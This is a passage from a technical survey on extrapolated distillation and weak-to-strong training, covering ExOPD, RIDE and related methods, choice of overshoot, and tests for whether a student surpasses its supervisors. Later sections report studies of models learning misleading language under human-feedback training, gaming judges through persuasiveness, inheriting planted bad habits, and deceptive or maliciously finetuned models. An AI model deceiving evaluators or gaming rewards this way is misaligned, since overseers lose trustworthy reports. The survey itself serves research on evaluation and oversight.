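The extrapolated model beat the fully trained one when θ_1 was trained on a fifth of the data, but not when it was trained on two-fifths. With two-fifths, even a small α made the extrapolated model's responses much longer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that θ_1 had by then learned length as a shortcut, since preferred responses in the data averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. A better θ_1 therefore doesn't always give a better direction for extrapolation.

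ExPO also needs θ_1 to have been trained from θ_0. Extrapolating between models finetuned from different bases made the resulting model collapse, and extrapolating between models trained separately from the same base gave no improvement. ExPO therefore can't be used with most pairs of unrelated supervisors.

### A target beyond the teacher's probabilities

Probabilities are easier to compare than parameters, because two models of different sizes can both assign probabilities to the same text. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers, and a stronger model, the teacher, gives its probability for each token. If S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to an answer, training minimises the average of log S - log T over the student's answers. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the student from the teacher, and it is zero when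 their probabilities match.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add a weaker model, the reference, with probabilities R. Their method, ExOPD, is equivalent to minimising

(1 + α) × divergence from the teacher - α × divergence from the reference

Each divergence is a risk in the sense used so far, since it measures how far the student disagrees with one supervisor, and the weaker supervisor's risk has a negative weight. In the full expression, log S appears 1 + α times with a plus sign and α times with a minus sign, which leaves

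average over the student's answers of [log S - (1 + α) log T + α log R]

Apart from a constant, this is the student's divergence from a single new distribution. It is therefore lowest when the student equals that distribution:

log S = (1 + α) log T - α log R - constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Yang and colleagues write λ for 1 + α and derive the same target by treating log T - log R as a reward. The objective has a lower limit as long as the reference gives every answer some probability, unlike an objective that puts a fixed negative weight on the log loss of a label.

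For a question with two possible answers, the formula gives these chances of a wrong answer:

| Reference | Teacher | Target, α = 0.25 | Target, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 80% | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | 36% | 86% |

Where the teacher errs less often than the reference, the target errs even less often, and it can be mostly right where both models are mostly wrong. If both models make an error equally often, extrapolation leaves its rate unchanged. In the bottom row, the teacher makes an error that the reference does not, and extrapolation makes that error dominant.

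Actual training is a little cruder. It credits each token with

log T - log S + α(log T - log R)

for that token alone, and ignores how the token affects the rest of the answer.

### Passing the teacher on mathematics and code

Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning to train two teachers from it, one on 57,000 mathematics problems and one on 25,000 programming tasks. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer or a program that passed every test, and 0 otherwise. The student then started from the original model, which was also the reference, and trained on the teacher's probabilities for 50 steps.

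| Model | Mathematics, four benchmarks | Code, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (student before training) | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 | not tested |
| ExPO | 45.8 | 61.0 |
| Student, α = 0 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, α = 0.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The student with α = 0.25 outperformed its teacher on all seven benchmarks. With negative values of α, students landed between the original model and the teacher in both accuracy and response length, so α seems to control how far the student moves from the original model. At α = 0.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell.

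The gain is smaller than a linear extrapolation would predict. The teacher is 30.6 points ahead of the original model on mathematics, and a quarter of that is 7.7 points, but the student gained only 2.0. Yang and colleagues also chose 0.25 after seeing results on these benchmarks, which inflates the score slightly. They kept that value in their later experiments, including one where a single student learned from both teachers and scored 47.7 and 62.0.

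Training the teacher for longer can beat extrapolation, though the extra training in the table was too short to show it. With 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning in total, instead of 500 for mathematics and 300 for code, the teachers reached 51.9 on mathematics and 63.1 on code, well above what extrapolation achieved with the earlier teachers. Students of these stronger teachers scored 52.2 and 64.3, so the gain from extrapolation shrank to 0.3 points on mathematics but held up at 1.2 points on code. The smaller gain on mathematics fits the idea that extrapolation works best when training has stopped early.

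With a much larger teacher, extrapolation helped but did not bring students up to the teacher's level, because a better target is of limited use to a student that cannot yet match its current teacher. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, scored 59.7 on mathematics. Raising α from 0 to 0.25 improved a student with 4 billion parameters from 42.6 to 45.3 and one with 1.7 billion from 23.1 to 25.4.

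In those runs the reference was the student's starting model, so the difference between teacher and reference included everything that separates a large model from a small one. Yang and colleagues argue that a better reference is the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning, because the difference then contains only what that training changed. Using this reference improved results in both mathematics and code with a four-billion-parameter teacher. However, this method takes more computation, and many developers don't release the earlier version of the model.

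In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with four mixture-of-experts models. They made a teacher from each model by activating more of its experts per token and applying reinforcement learning, then used ExOPD to train the original version. ExOPD worked better than ordinary distillation, and the final student often outperformed its teacher despite using fewer experts.

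### Extrapolating internal representations

Other researchers had much less success with ExOPD. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, compared it with their own method, RIDE, which extrapolates *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. If h_T and h_R are the hidden states of the teacher and the reference on the same text, the student's target is

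(1 + α)h_T - αh_R

and training reduces the squared distance to it. This is the calculation that combined answers of 12 and 14 into 10, repeated for thousands of numbers. It requires the teacher and the student to descend from the same model.

Li, Chen and colleagues give two reasons for preferring hidden states. First, the step that turns hidden states into probabilities shrinks some differences far more than others. In one pair of models, the 512 directions it shrinks most held 79.8% of the hidden-state difference between teacher and reference, but only 30.0% of the difference in output scores. Second, ExOPD's training signal is noisy because it is estimated from one sampled token at a time.

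They trained four students on mathematics, with teachers that had again improved through reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three benchmarks and three training runs:

| Starting model | Before training | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD, α = 0.25 | Hidden states, α = 0 | RIDE, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
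| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 18.3 |

RIDE scored above the teacher every time, but by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and its scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so this is weak evidence that it surpasses the teacher. The evidence that α = 0.25 beats α = 0 is stronger, with gains of 1.0 to 4.1 points. But part of that gain may not depend on the direction in which the target is moved. On R1-Distill-1.5B, moving the target the same distance in a random direction gave 55.0, compared with 54.5 for plain matching and 56.4 for RIDE.

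In the experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, ExOPD fell below the teacher on all four models. Extrapolation can't be the only cause, because ordinary distillation also fell below the teacher each time, and on three models it left the student worse than before training. Ordinary distillation had roughly matched the teacher in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who used 1,024 responses per training step. Li, Chen and colleagues used 16, which makes the training signal much noisier.

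Li, Chen and colleagues measured that noise on R1-Distill-1.5B. Its variance was approximately

0.0096 - 0.0421α + 0.153α²

At α = 0.5 the noise given by the formula is 2.8 times its value at zero, and at α = 1 it is 12.6 times. They say this is why ExOPD got worse as α rose. But accuracy had already dropped by three points at α = 0.25, even though the formula gives slightly less noise there than at zero, so something else must have contributed.

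### Image generators and larger values of α

*DexOPD* (Ke, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest sweep, on a model that generates images. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, predicting at each step a *velocity*, the direction in which the image should change. The three teachers were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each specialised through reinforcement learning in one skill: placing the right objects in a scene, writing legible text or making images visually appealing. During image generation, Ke and colleagues added α times the difference between a teacher's velocity and the base model's, for values of α from 0 to 2. They did not train a student.

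| α | Text teacher: legible text | Text teacher: right objects | Visual teacher: aesthetic score | Visual teacher: right objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.662 | 6.22 | 0.479 |
| 0.4 | 0.958 | 0.591 | 6.35 | 0.501 |
| 0.8 | 0.962 | 0.561 | 6.42 | 0.450 |
| 1.2 | 0.956 | 0.515 | 6.40 | 0.390 |
| 1.6 | 0.954 | 0.470 | 6.28 | 0.333 |
| 2.0 | 0.949 | 0.428 | 6.08 | 0.229 |

Both teachers scored highest on their own task at α = 0.8. The object teacher peaked at 1.4, where its score rose from 0.953 to 0.966. The small gains on the main task came with large losses elsewhere. At α = 0.2, the smallest step in the sweep, the object teacher's score for legible text had already dropped from 0.652 to 0.416.

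The visual teacher's peak was on the aesthetic score in the table, but its training had rewarded three other measures of image quality. On those three, extrapolation brought essentially no improvement at any α, and by α = 2 all had fallen. Reinforcement learning seems to have already raised the measures it rewarded as far as it could, leaving room for improvement only on a related measure.

Ke and colleagues then trained one student on all three teachers at α = 1.2. Their full method also adds a reward-based signal, so the run without that signal is the cleanest test of extrapolation. In that run, the student beat the object teacher (0.967 to 0.953) and the visual teacher (6.44 to 6.22), but not the text teacher (0.941 to 0.944).

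### Choosing α

The best value depends on what the method extrapolates, so a value that suits one method can't be assumed to suit another. For log-probabilities, 0.25 worked and 0.5 was unstable. For hidden states, the useful range was about 0.15 to 0.35, and for image velocities, results peaked at values between 0.8 and 1.4. Later work on language models has nevertheless tended to copy 0.25, as *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) does for every ExOPD run it uses as a comparison.

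The student's actual overshoot may also differ from the chosen α. With RIDE at α = 0.25, the student's final-layer hidden states moved 1.69 times as far as the teacher's along the line from the reference, an overshoot of 0.69. Anyone who uses hidden states can measure the overshoot directly.

It makes sense to begin with α = 0. If the student cannot match its teacher there, the problem lies in the distillation, and extrapolating will not fix it. The next step can be to sweep α without a student, as Ke and colleagues did. For language models, this means running both models on each token and combining their probabilities, which is slow but takes much less compute than training a student for every value. When one model was trained from the other's parameters, extrapolating the parameters takes even less compute. The sweep shows roughly where the target stops improving, though a student may fail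 at a smaller α.

Scoring the sweep requires something other than the two models. Zheng and colleagues used a reward model that had played no part in training any of the twelve models. For supervisors, a set of clean labels would serve the same purpose. If several values score about equally well, the smallest is the safest choice, because losses on other tasks tend to keep growing after the main score has levelled off.

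A single α also has very different effects at different points in a text. Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of 1% and the reference gives it 0.01%, while they nearly agree on everything else. The target probability for that token is

| α | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 3% | 9% | 50% | 99% |

The teacher almost never writes this token, but at α = 1 the student is trained to write it half the time. If the reference's 0.01% is slightly inaccurate, which is likely for such a rare event, the target is badly wrong.

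*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) therefore limits the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at each point in the text, and reduces the extrapolation wherever it would exceed that limit. With a limit of 0.1, the token in the example could never get a probability above about 8%, whatever the value of α. When Qwen3-8B taught a four-billion-parameter base model, the method scored 47.2 on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.6 for ordinary distillation. The method also changes the direction of extrapolation and the training loss, so the limit accounts for only part of the gain.

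*REOPD* (2026) instead adjusts the strength for each token according to how much the student and teacher disagree, and for each batch according to how reliable the signal seems. *RISE* (2026), in which a model extrapolates from its own earlier version, steadily lowers α toward zero during training. It also repeats reinforcement learning before each round of extrapolation to keep the direction up to date.

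### Signs of going too far

Longer answers are the most common warning. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, responses kept getting longer as α rose, including at values where accuracy had begun to fall. They suggest that the difference in log-probabilities favours length. Fang and colleagues propose another cause, that extrapolation raises rare tokens which lead to repetition or needlessly prolonged reasoning. But length is not a reliable sign on its own. In the runs by Li, Chen and colleagues on R1-Distill-1.5B, too much extrapolation made responses longer with ExOPD and slightly shorter with RIDE:

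| α | ExOPD: accuracy | ExOPD: correct format | ExOPD: tokens | RIDE: accuracy | RIDE: correct format | RIDE: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9 | 81% | 6,998 | 54.3 | 97% | 5,726 |
| 0.25 | 49.9 | 76% | 7,404 | 55.4 | 97% | 5,569 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 84% | 6,300 | 52.3 | 77% | 5,514 |
| 1 | 46.2 | 64% | 8,704 | 52.4 | 86% | 5,325 |

Each row comes from a single run per method, which may be why the numbers don't change smoothly. For both methods, the worst results came with failures to put the answer in the required format. The ExOPD runs at α = 0.25 and 0.5 peaked within the first 150 of 500 steps and then declined, so comparing only final scores would miss the student's best performance in those runs.

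Extreme probability ratios can give an earlier warning, since they are visible before any benchmark score changes. Yang and colleagues attribute the instability at α = 0.5 to students optimizing for the few tokens with the largest ratios. A user can record the largest values of log T - log R on the student's own answers and read the passages where they occur. If most of the training signal comes from a few tokens that don't affect correctness, α is too high or the reference is poor.

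A less visible sign is a bad habit that the student shows only some of the time. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers, a mistake that the students almost never made. The students picked up almost none of it within 42 steps of ordinary distillation. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates, which are smaller for tokens to which the student already gives a low probability. When they enlarged the updates at the point where the list could end early, students picked up the mistake. With α = 0.4, five of six students still did not pick it up. In the sixth, the error rate rose by an average of 23.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 70.

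Once a student occasionally makes such a mistake, training pulls its error rate toward the extrapolated rate. If the teacher errs on 20% of answers and the reference on 1%, the extrapolated rate is 47% at α = 0.4. Tests that always take the student's most probable answer can miss this, since that answer may still be right. Li, Jiang and colleagues recommend also checking answers sampled at random from the student.

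Scores on other tasks also need checking. In the sweep by Ke and colleagues, the text teacher still beat its original score for legible text at α = 2, but a measure of how much people would like its images had fallen from 0.90 to -0.24.

### Where the direction came from

These are the most direct demonstrations that a negative weight on a weaker model can take a student past a stronger one. But the teachers in the language experiments with ExOPD and RIDE had all improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the image teachers had improved on fixed rewards. The change from reference to teacher was therefore already progress toward a measured goal before anyone extrapolated it.

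The connection is exact in an idealised case. Suppose the teacher is the best possible model for a reward r, minus a penalty of strength b on its divergence from the reference. Then

log T = log R + r/b - constant

Putting this into the formula for the target gives

log S = log R + (1 + α)r/b - constant

This is the best model for the same reward with a weaker penalty, b/(1 + α). At α = 0.25, the penalty is 20% weaker. Extrapolation in this case does what further training on the same reward would do, and inherits whatever is wrong with the reward. (Yang and colleagues trained their teachers with no such penalty, so for their results the formula is only an analogy.)

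In these experiments, the reward for mathematics was agreement with an answer key. The student outperformed a model that had learned from the key, but it did not outperform the key, which was the most accurate supervisor. If a person's judgements had replaced the key, the same procedure would have moved the student further toward what that person approves of, including what they approve by mistake.

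Two supervisors with different accuracy usually differ in style and habits too, so the difference between them is a less certain direction for extrapolation. The teachers here differed from their references in nearly nothing but the effects of one round of training. To approximate this with human supervisors, someone could train a model on hurried judgements, train it further on careful judgements of the same questions, and use the two versions as reference and teacher, though none of these studies tried this. The difference between the versions would still include the effects of extra training, and choosing α would still require clean labels.

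## Testing whether the student has passed the best supervisor

A test of extrapolation has to rule out two other possibilities. The student may have passed its best supervisor without any negative weights, or it may look better than that supervisor without being more accurate.

### Choosing the comparators

Three comparisons are the minimum:

- The best supervisor itself. If the student loses to it, using the supervisor directly would have been better.
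- A student trained only on the best supervisor's labels. If the extrapolated student does no better than this one, the gain came from the student's own knowledge.
- A student trained on the best mixture without negative weights. If the extrapolated student does no better than this one, the negative weights added nothing.

The comparison students need the same pretrained model, the same questions and the same amount of tuning as the extrapolated one.

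Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, provide realistic numbers for these comparators. Their student, Qwen-7B, learned to judge whether answers to science exam questions were correct. Its supervisors were five models with about a billion parameters each. The students in this table trained with the extra confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced:

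| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best supervisor | 73.1% |
| Student of the best supervisor | 83.8% |
| Best student of any single supervisor | 84.3% |
| Student of three supervisors, simple mixture | 83.1% |
| Student of five supervisors, simple mixture | 85.3% |
| Student of five supervisors, Bayesian method | 86.6% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 89.8% |

An extrapolated student that scored 83% here would be ten points above the best supervisor, but no better than a student trained on only one of the five supervisors. The most accurate supervisor also didn't produce the most accurate student, although the differences between the top single-supervisor students are within the variation between runs. It is therefore safer to train one student per supervisor and compare with the best of these students. On a text-generation task in the same study, a student of one supervisor scored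 below that supervisor, so any of the three comparators can be the hardest to beat.

Finding the best mixture can take little compute. Li and Cai point out that for linear students, training on a weighted combination of labels gives the same result as combining separately trained students with the same weights. After training one student per supervisor, one can therefore try any set of weights, positive or negative, without further training. This equivalence doesn't hold exactly for finetuned language models, so there the shortcut only helps to narrow down the candidates.

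### RAVEN and other mixtures

RAVEN, which learns its weights during training, is a natural choice of mixture if the student will face questions unlike those it trained on. Jeon and colleagues found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its weak supervisors under such a shift. In tests on image classification, text classification and preference alignment, RAVEN beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data and matched or beat them on familiar data.

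Accurate supervisors might gain weight when the weights are learned during training. The simplest method, which may differ from RAVEN's, chooses both the student and the non-negative weights to minimise the weighted sum of the risks. Suppose three supervisors have random error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the student makes random mistakes on 10% of questions. Its risks are then 18%, 26% and 34%, so the sum is lowest when the best supervisor has all the weight. V-REx instead gives more weight to the supervisor with the highest risk.

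But low risk can also mean that a supervisor is easy to imitate. If one supervisor were a keyword rule that the student could learn perfectly, that rule could end up with all the weight. Learned weights therefore need checking against clean labels. For this comparison, the learned weights should also stay at or above zero, so that any remaining difference comes from the negative weights.

Earlier methods combined supervisors in other ways. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted AdaBoost, a classic method that trains a series of models, each concentrating on the mistakes of those before it. If ε is a model's weighted error and ε₀ is its error before finetuning, its weight is

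log((1 - ε)/ε) - log((1 - ε₀)/ε₀)

When ε₀ is 60%, a model with 40% error gets a weight of 0.81 and one with 50% error gets 0.41. The procedure stops when a new model is no better than the untuned one, so no weight is negative.

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) trained up to eight image classifiers on different sets of classes to act as specialist supervisors. They assigned each image to the specialist whose answer was closest to the student's current one, and discarded labels that the student's predictions contradicted too strongly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method increased the recovered share of the performance gap by more than 15% compared with a single general supervisor.

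*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) takes the filtering further by giving each weak label a trust score and training only on labels with high scores. Across world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the resulting students matched and sometimes surpassed students trained on correct labels, which are the usual ceiling. Using a trained student as the next supervisor added to the gains. The method is a demanding comparison because it achieves these results without pushing the student away from any supervisor.

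None of these methods can select a right answer that no supervisor gives. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes the related point that two biased sources of data generally cannot be mixed into an estimate that converges on the truth. Questions that every supervisor gets wrong are therefore the most informative for comparing extrapolation with a mixture. Both students may answer some of them correctly from their own knowledge, but if the extrapolated student gets more of them right, the negative weights are a likely reason.

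### Comparators that use fewer supervisors or none

A student may not need the supervisors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains reward models without human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it did 6% better on average than training on 512 human labels, and with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku it did 15.2% better. Training Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 human labels worked better than the unsupervised method, especially on two difficult sets of questions where most of the other reward models scored close to chance. If an extrapolated student only matches an unsupervised one, the supervisors probably contributed little.

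Another comparator is a student trained directly on the clean labels that the extrapolation used for choosing its weights. Li and Cai compare the two for linear students with normally distributed data. As before, R is the error that the best affine weights leave, and σ² is the noise variance of the n clean labels. With two supervisors, weights chosen on those labels give an expected error of

R + (σ² + R)/(n - 2)

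on top of the error that the student's features make unavoidable. A method that uses only the clean labels has an expected error of at least σ²D/n, where D is roughly the number of independent features that matter for the answer. With σ² = 1, R = 0.1 and D = 50, the supervisors are clearly worth using at 200 clean labels, where the errors are 0.106 and at least 0.25. The advantage ends near 490 labels. At 1,000, the supervisors still leave an error of 0.101, while the clean labels alone might bring it down to 0.05.

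### Hiding the best supervisor

The comparisons so far show whether extrapolation helped, but not whether it moved the student toward a better supervisor. One way to check is to hide the best supervisor and extrapolate from the rest. For instance, with supervisors at 10%, 20% and 30% error, the user would hide the 10% supervisor. The user would then choose the weights, the overshoot and the stopping point using only the other two, because in a real attempt the better supervisor doesn't exist.

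Agreement with the hidden supervisor is a poor measure of success. Suppose the hidden supervisor and the best visible one disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and clean labels show that the hidden one is right on 700. Three students might answer like this:

| Student | Agrees with hidden supervisor when it is right (of 700) | Agrees when it is wrong (of 300) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overshoot | 210 | 90 | 420 |
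| Extrapolated, case 1 | 630 | 270 | 660 |
| Extrapolated, case 2 | 630 | 60 | 870 |

In case 1 the student has moved toward the hidden supervisor and copies its mistakes. It agrees with that supervisor on 900 questions but is less accurate. In case 2 the student agrees with the hidden supervisor on only 690 questions and has passed it, at least on this set. The full test should also include questions on which the two supervisors agree, since both can be wrong. The student without overshoot belongs in the table because ordinary training can also bring a student closer to a supervisor it has never seen.

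No one seems to have published a test of exactly this kind. The nearest work is by Agrawal and colleagues, who hid difficult questions rather than a supervisor. They trained weak models on easy questions, had those models label hard ones, and trained a stronger student on the results. Compared with earlier training, the student improved by up to 3.2% on questions like those its supervisors had learned from, and by up to 2.4% on harder ones. They present this setup as a stand-in for tasks beyond human ability, where correct answers are unavailable.

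### Why success below the top may not continue above it

Suppose three supervisors estimate a quantity as 16, 13 and 11. The user hides the supervisor who answers 11 and extrapolates from the other two with an overshoot of 2/3. This gives 13 - 2/3 × 3 = 11, which matches the hidden answer exactly. Applying the same overshoot to 13 and 11 gives 11 - 2/3 × 2 = 9.67. This reduces the error from 1 to 0.33 if the truth is 10, but raises it from 0 to 1.33 if the truth is 11, because the best supervisor was already right. The extrapolation matches the hidden supervisor equally well in both cases, so the match doesn't show which case holds.

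The kind of mistakes may also change as supervisors get better. A poor supervisor might differ from an average one mainly in carelessness, while the best supervisor's remaining mistakes might come from a misconception that all three share. Extrapolating from the poor and average supervisors would then reduce careless mistakes and do well in the test, but there would be few careless mistakes left to remove when extrapolating from the best supervisor.

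The student's pretraining adds another difficulty. Burns and colleagues warn that models are pretrained on text by people who can already do the tasks in such experiments. A student may therefore reach the level of a hidden human expert by recalling what experts have written. It would have much less to recall on tasks that no person can do well.

Repeating the test at several levels gives better evidence than one success. With five supervisors, the user can hide the best one, then the best two, then the best three. If extrapolation gains six points from the weakest pair, three from the next pair and one from the pair just below the best supervisor, there is little reason to expect much improvement beyond the best supervisor. A steady gain would be more encouraging, but it couldn't rule out a misconception that everyone shares.

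### Scoring the disagreements

After training, the comparison between the student and its best supervisor should focus on questions they answer differently. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those questions don't affect the difference in accuracy. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same data, uses only the disagreements.

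Suppose the student and the supervisor disagree on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the student is right in 60% of those cases. It is then right where the supervisor is wrong on 3% of all questions, and wrong where the supervisor is right on 2%. The net gain is 1 percentage point. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect such a gain. If d is the rate of disagreement and g is the net gain, it becomes

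N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d - g²) / g²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. For d = 0.05 and g = 0.01, N is about 3,900. The student and the supervisor must both answer all N questions, but only the 5% on which they disagree, about 200 questions, need clean labels.

| Student right in | Net gain | Disagreements to check | Questions to answer |
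|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of disagreements | 0.5 points | 785 | 15,700 |
| 60% | 1 point | 196 | 3,900 |
| 70% | 2 points | 49 | 970 |

With 196 disagreements, the student has to be right in about 112 for the result to be significant. Testing the student and the supervisor on separate sets of questions would take far more clean labels, about 13,500 for each if their accuracies were 91% and 90%.

More disagreement makes the same net gain harder to detect. If the student differed from the supervisor on 20% of questions and gained only one point, it would be right in 52.5% of disagreements, and someone would have to check about 3,100 of them. A large overshoot, which tends to change more answers, can therefore make a test require more checking even when it does no harm. When questions have more than two possible answers, the student and the supervisor can also disagree and both be wrong. Those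 cases use up clean labels without showing which is better.

Kotawala shows that three of five standard sample size calculators lead to about half the right number of questions if the user makes the obvious adjustment for testing both models on the same questions. In one example, they lead to 515 questions instead of 1,028. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small to meet the same standard of 5% and 80%. When Kotawala allowed for questions in the same subject being related, the number rose to six.

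Related questions are a particular problem for extrapolation, because negative weights can change the answers to a whole type of question at once. If 200 disagreements come from five types of question, and the student is entirely right or entirely wrong on each type, the disagreements provide little more evidence than five independent observations. Reporting gains and losses by type would show this, as well as whether the student's new mistakes, which affect 2% of all questions in the main example, fall where they do the most harm.

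This test should use different labels from those used to choose the overshoot. Li and Cai note that a confidence interval computed for one fixed set of weights loses its guarantee if the same labels were used to select the weights. The simplest solution is to choose one student on one set of clean labels and test it on another. Testing five students at once, with the usual correction for multiple tests, would take about 290 disagreements for each student.

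All of this concerns one finished student, but a claim about the training method must also account for variation between runs. If accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is typical of Cui and colleagues' results, detecting a one-point advantage over another method takes about ten runs of each.

### Gains that are only apparent

If people or models judge the outputs, a student can improve its score by becoming more persuasive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested an AI assistant in shopping scenarios before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression.

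Extrapolation could make this worse if the supposedly better supervisor is the one whose answers people prefer. To detect the problem, evaluators can score only the final answer against a clean label and report the judges' preferences separately. They can also give judges pairs of responses that reach the same conclusion. If the judges still favour the student's response, some of its advantage in other comparisons probably comes from presentation.

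A subtler case is a student that has learned to predict what a better-informed person would say. It does improve on the best supervisor, but only up to the level of this idealised human judge. Suppose the judge would be right on 950 of 1,000 questions. A student that predicts the judge perfectly scores 95%, and so does a student that tries to give the true answer and makes unrelated mistakes on 5% of questions. We can tell them apart by the 50 questions the judge would get wrong, where the first student gets none right and the second gets about 47 right.

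Finding those 50 questions requires answers that don't depend on human judgement. Good candidates are experiments with results that surprised experts, programs that don't behave as experienced programmers expect, and conjectures that most mathematicians believed before someone disproved them. The examples must be new to the student, because otherwise it may remember the surprising answer.

Errors in the clean labels can also hide a student's gain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that their filtered labels were often better than the supposedly correct ones. A good student and a good supervisor tend to disagree on difficult questions, where such errors are most likely. If 10% of the clean labels were wrong at random, a student that was right in 60% of disagreements would appear to be right in 58%, and the number of disagreements to check would rise from 196 to about 306.

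Labels that share the supervisor's mistakes do more damage. Suppose the student is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, but the person providing the clean labels makes the same mistake as the supervisor in 15 of those 60. The student then appears to be right in only 45, which makes it look worse than its supervisor. More labels from the same person would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

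### When no correct labels exist

Nobody can provide clean labels for some questions, and these are often the ones for which people most want a better supervisor. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much an AI judge, the obvious substitute, can help. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of clean labels needed by more than half. Roughly speaking, such a judge might reduce 200 checked disagreements to 100, but not to ten or zero.

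A panel of judges may be no better than its best member. In Kohli's study, nine models voting together were right 77.7% of the time on one dataset, while the best single model was right 84.2% of the time. On another dataset the figures were 88.7% and 91.2%, and on a third they were nearly equal. A panel's approval is weak evidence that a student has passed the panel's best judge, because the panel is usually no more accurate than that judge.

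*Peer prediction* tries to reward honest answers without knowing which are correct. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, a small model predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The second participant earns

log P(first answer, given the second) - log P(first answer)

If a participant's answer raises the predicted probability from 40% to 60%, the participant earns log 1.5, or about 0.41. The method worked well when the participants were much larger than the model making the predictions, in some cases over 100 times larger. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. In a training experiment, rewards from a 0.135B-parameter model restored most of the truthfulness that an 8B-parameter model had lost through malicious finetuning.

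The theory behind peer prediction shows that honesty is a stable strategy when all participants share the same background beliefs, and approximately stable when there are many participants with varied beliefs. But an honest answer can still be wrong, and if every other participant shares a misconception, repeating it helps predict their answers. A student that has overcome the misconception may then score lower than one that still holds it. Peer prediction can therefore test whether a student reports what it believes, but not whether its beliefs are more accurate than everyone else's.

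Panels of human specialists can sometimes evaluate answers that no single member could produce. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, assign one specialist to each option of a multiple-choice question. A cardiologist, for instance, may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart disease. For each question, a randomly chosen specialist says whether their own option is correct. If there are K options and the student avoids the rejected option a fraction q of the time, its estimated accuracy is

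(K - 1)q - (K - 2)

With four options and q = 95%, that is 3 × 0.95 - 2 = 85%. A rejection carries less information than a full answer. For a student that is right 80% of the time, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 3.5 times as many rejections with four options, and 11 times as many with ten. To compare a student with a supervisor, it would be more efficient to ask only the two specialists whose options are in dispute.

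The estimate depends on specialists never rejecting the right option. If they rejected it 10% of the time when asked about it, a perfect student would appear about 90% accurate on four-option questions. The method also doesn't test open-ended questions or detect mistakes that an entire specialty makes.

A computer can check parts of other tasks. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify a formal proof, and running a program shows whether it passes its tests. A student that beats the supervisor on these parts has made real progress on them. Other parts remain unchecked, such as whether the formal statement captures the original question or whether the tests cover what the user needs. Extrapolation may improve the parts that can be checked and damage the others, especially if the user chose the overshoot using the same checks.

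*UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, uses automatic validators that look for reasons to reject a proposed answer instead of trying to prove it correct. The validators are often wrong, but they can help human reviewers decide what to examine. *UQ* measured their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions with known answers. This has the same weakness as the hidden-supervisor test, since a validator that works on solved questions may not work on unsolved ones.

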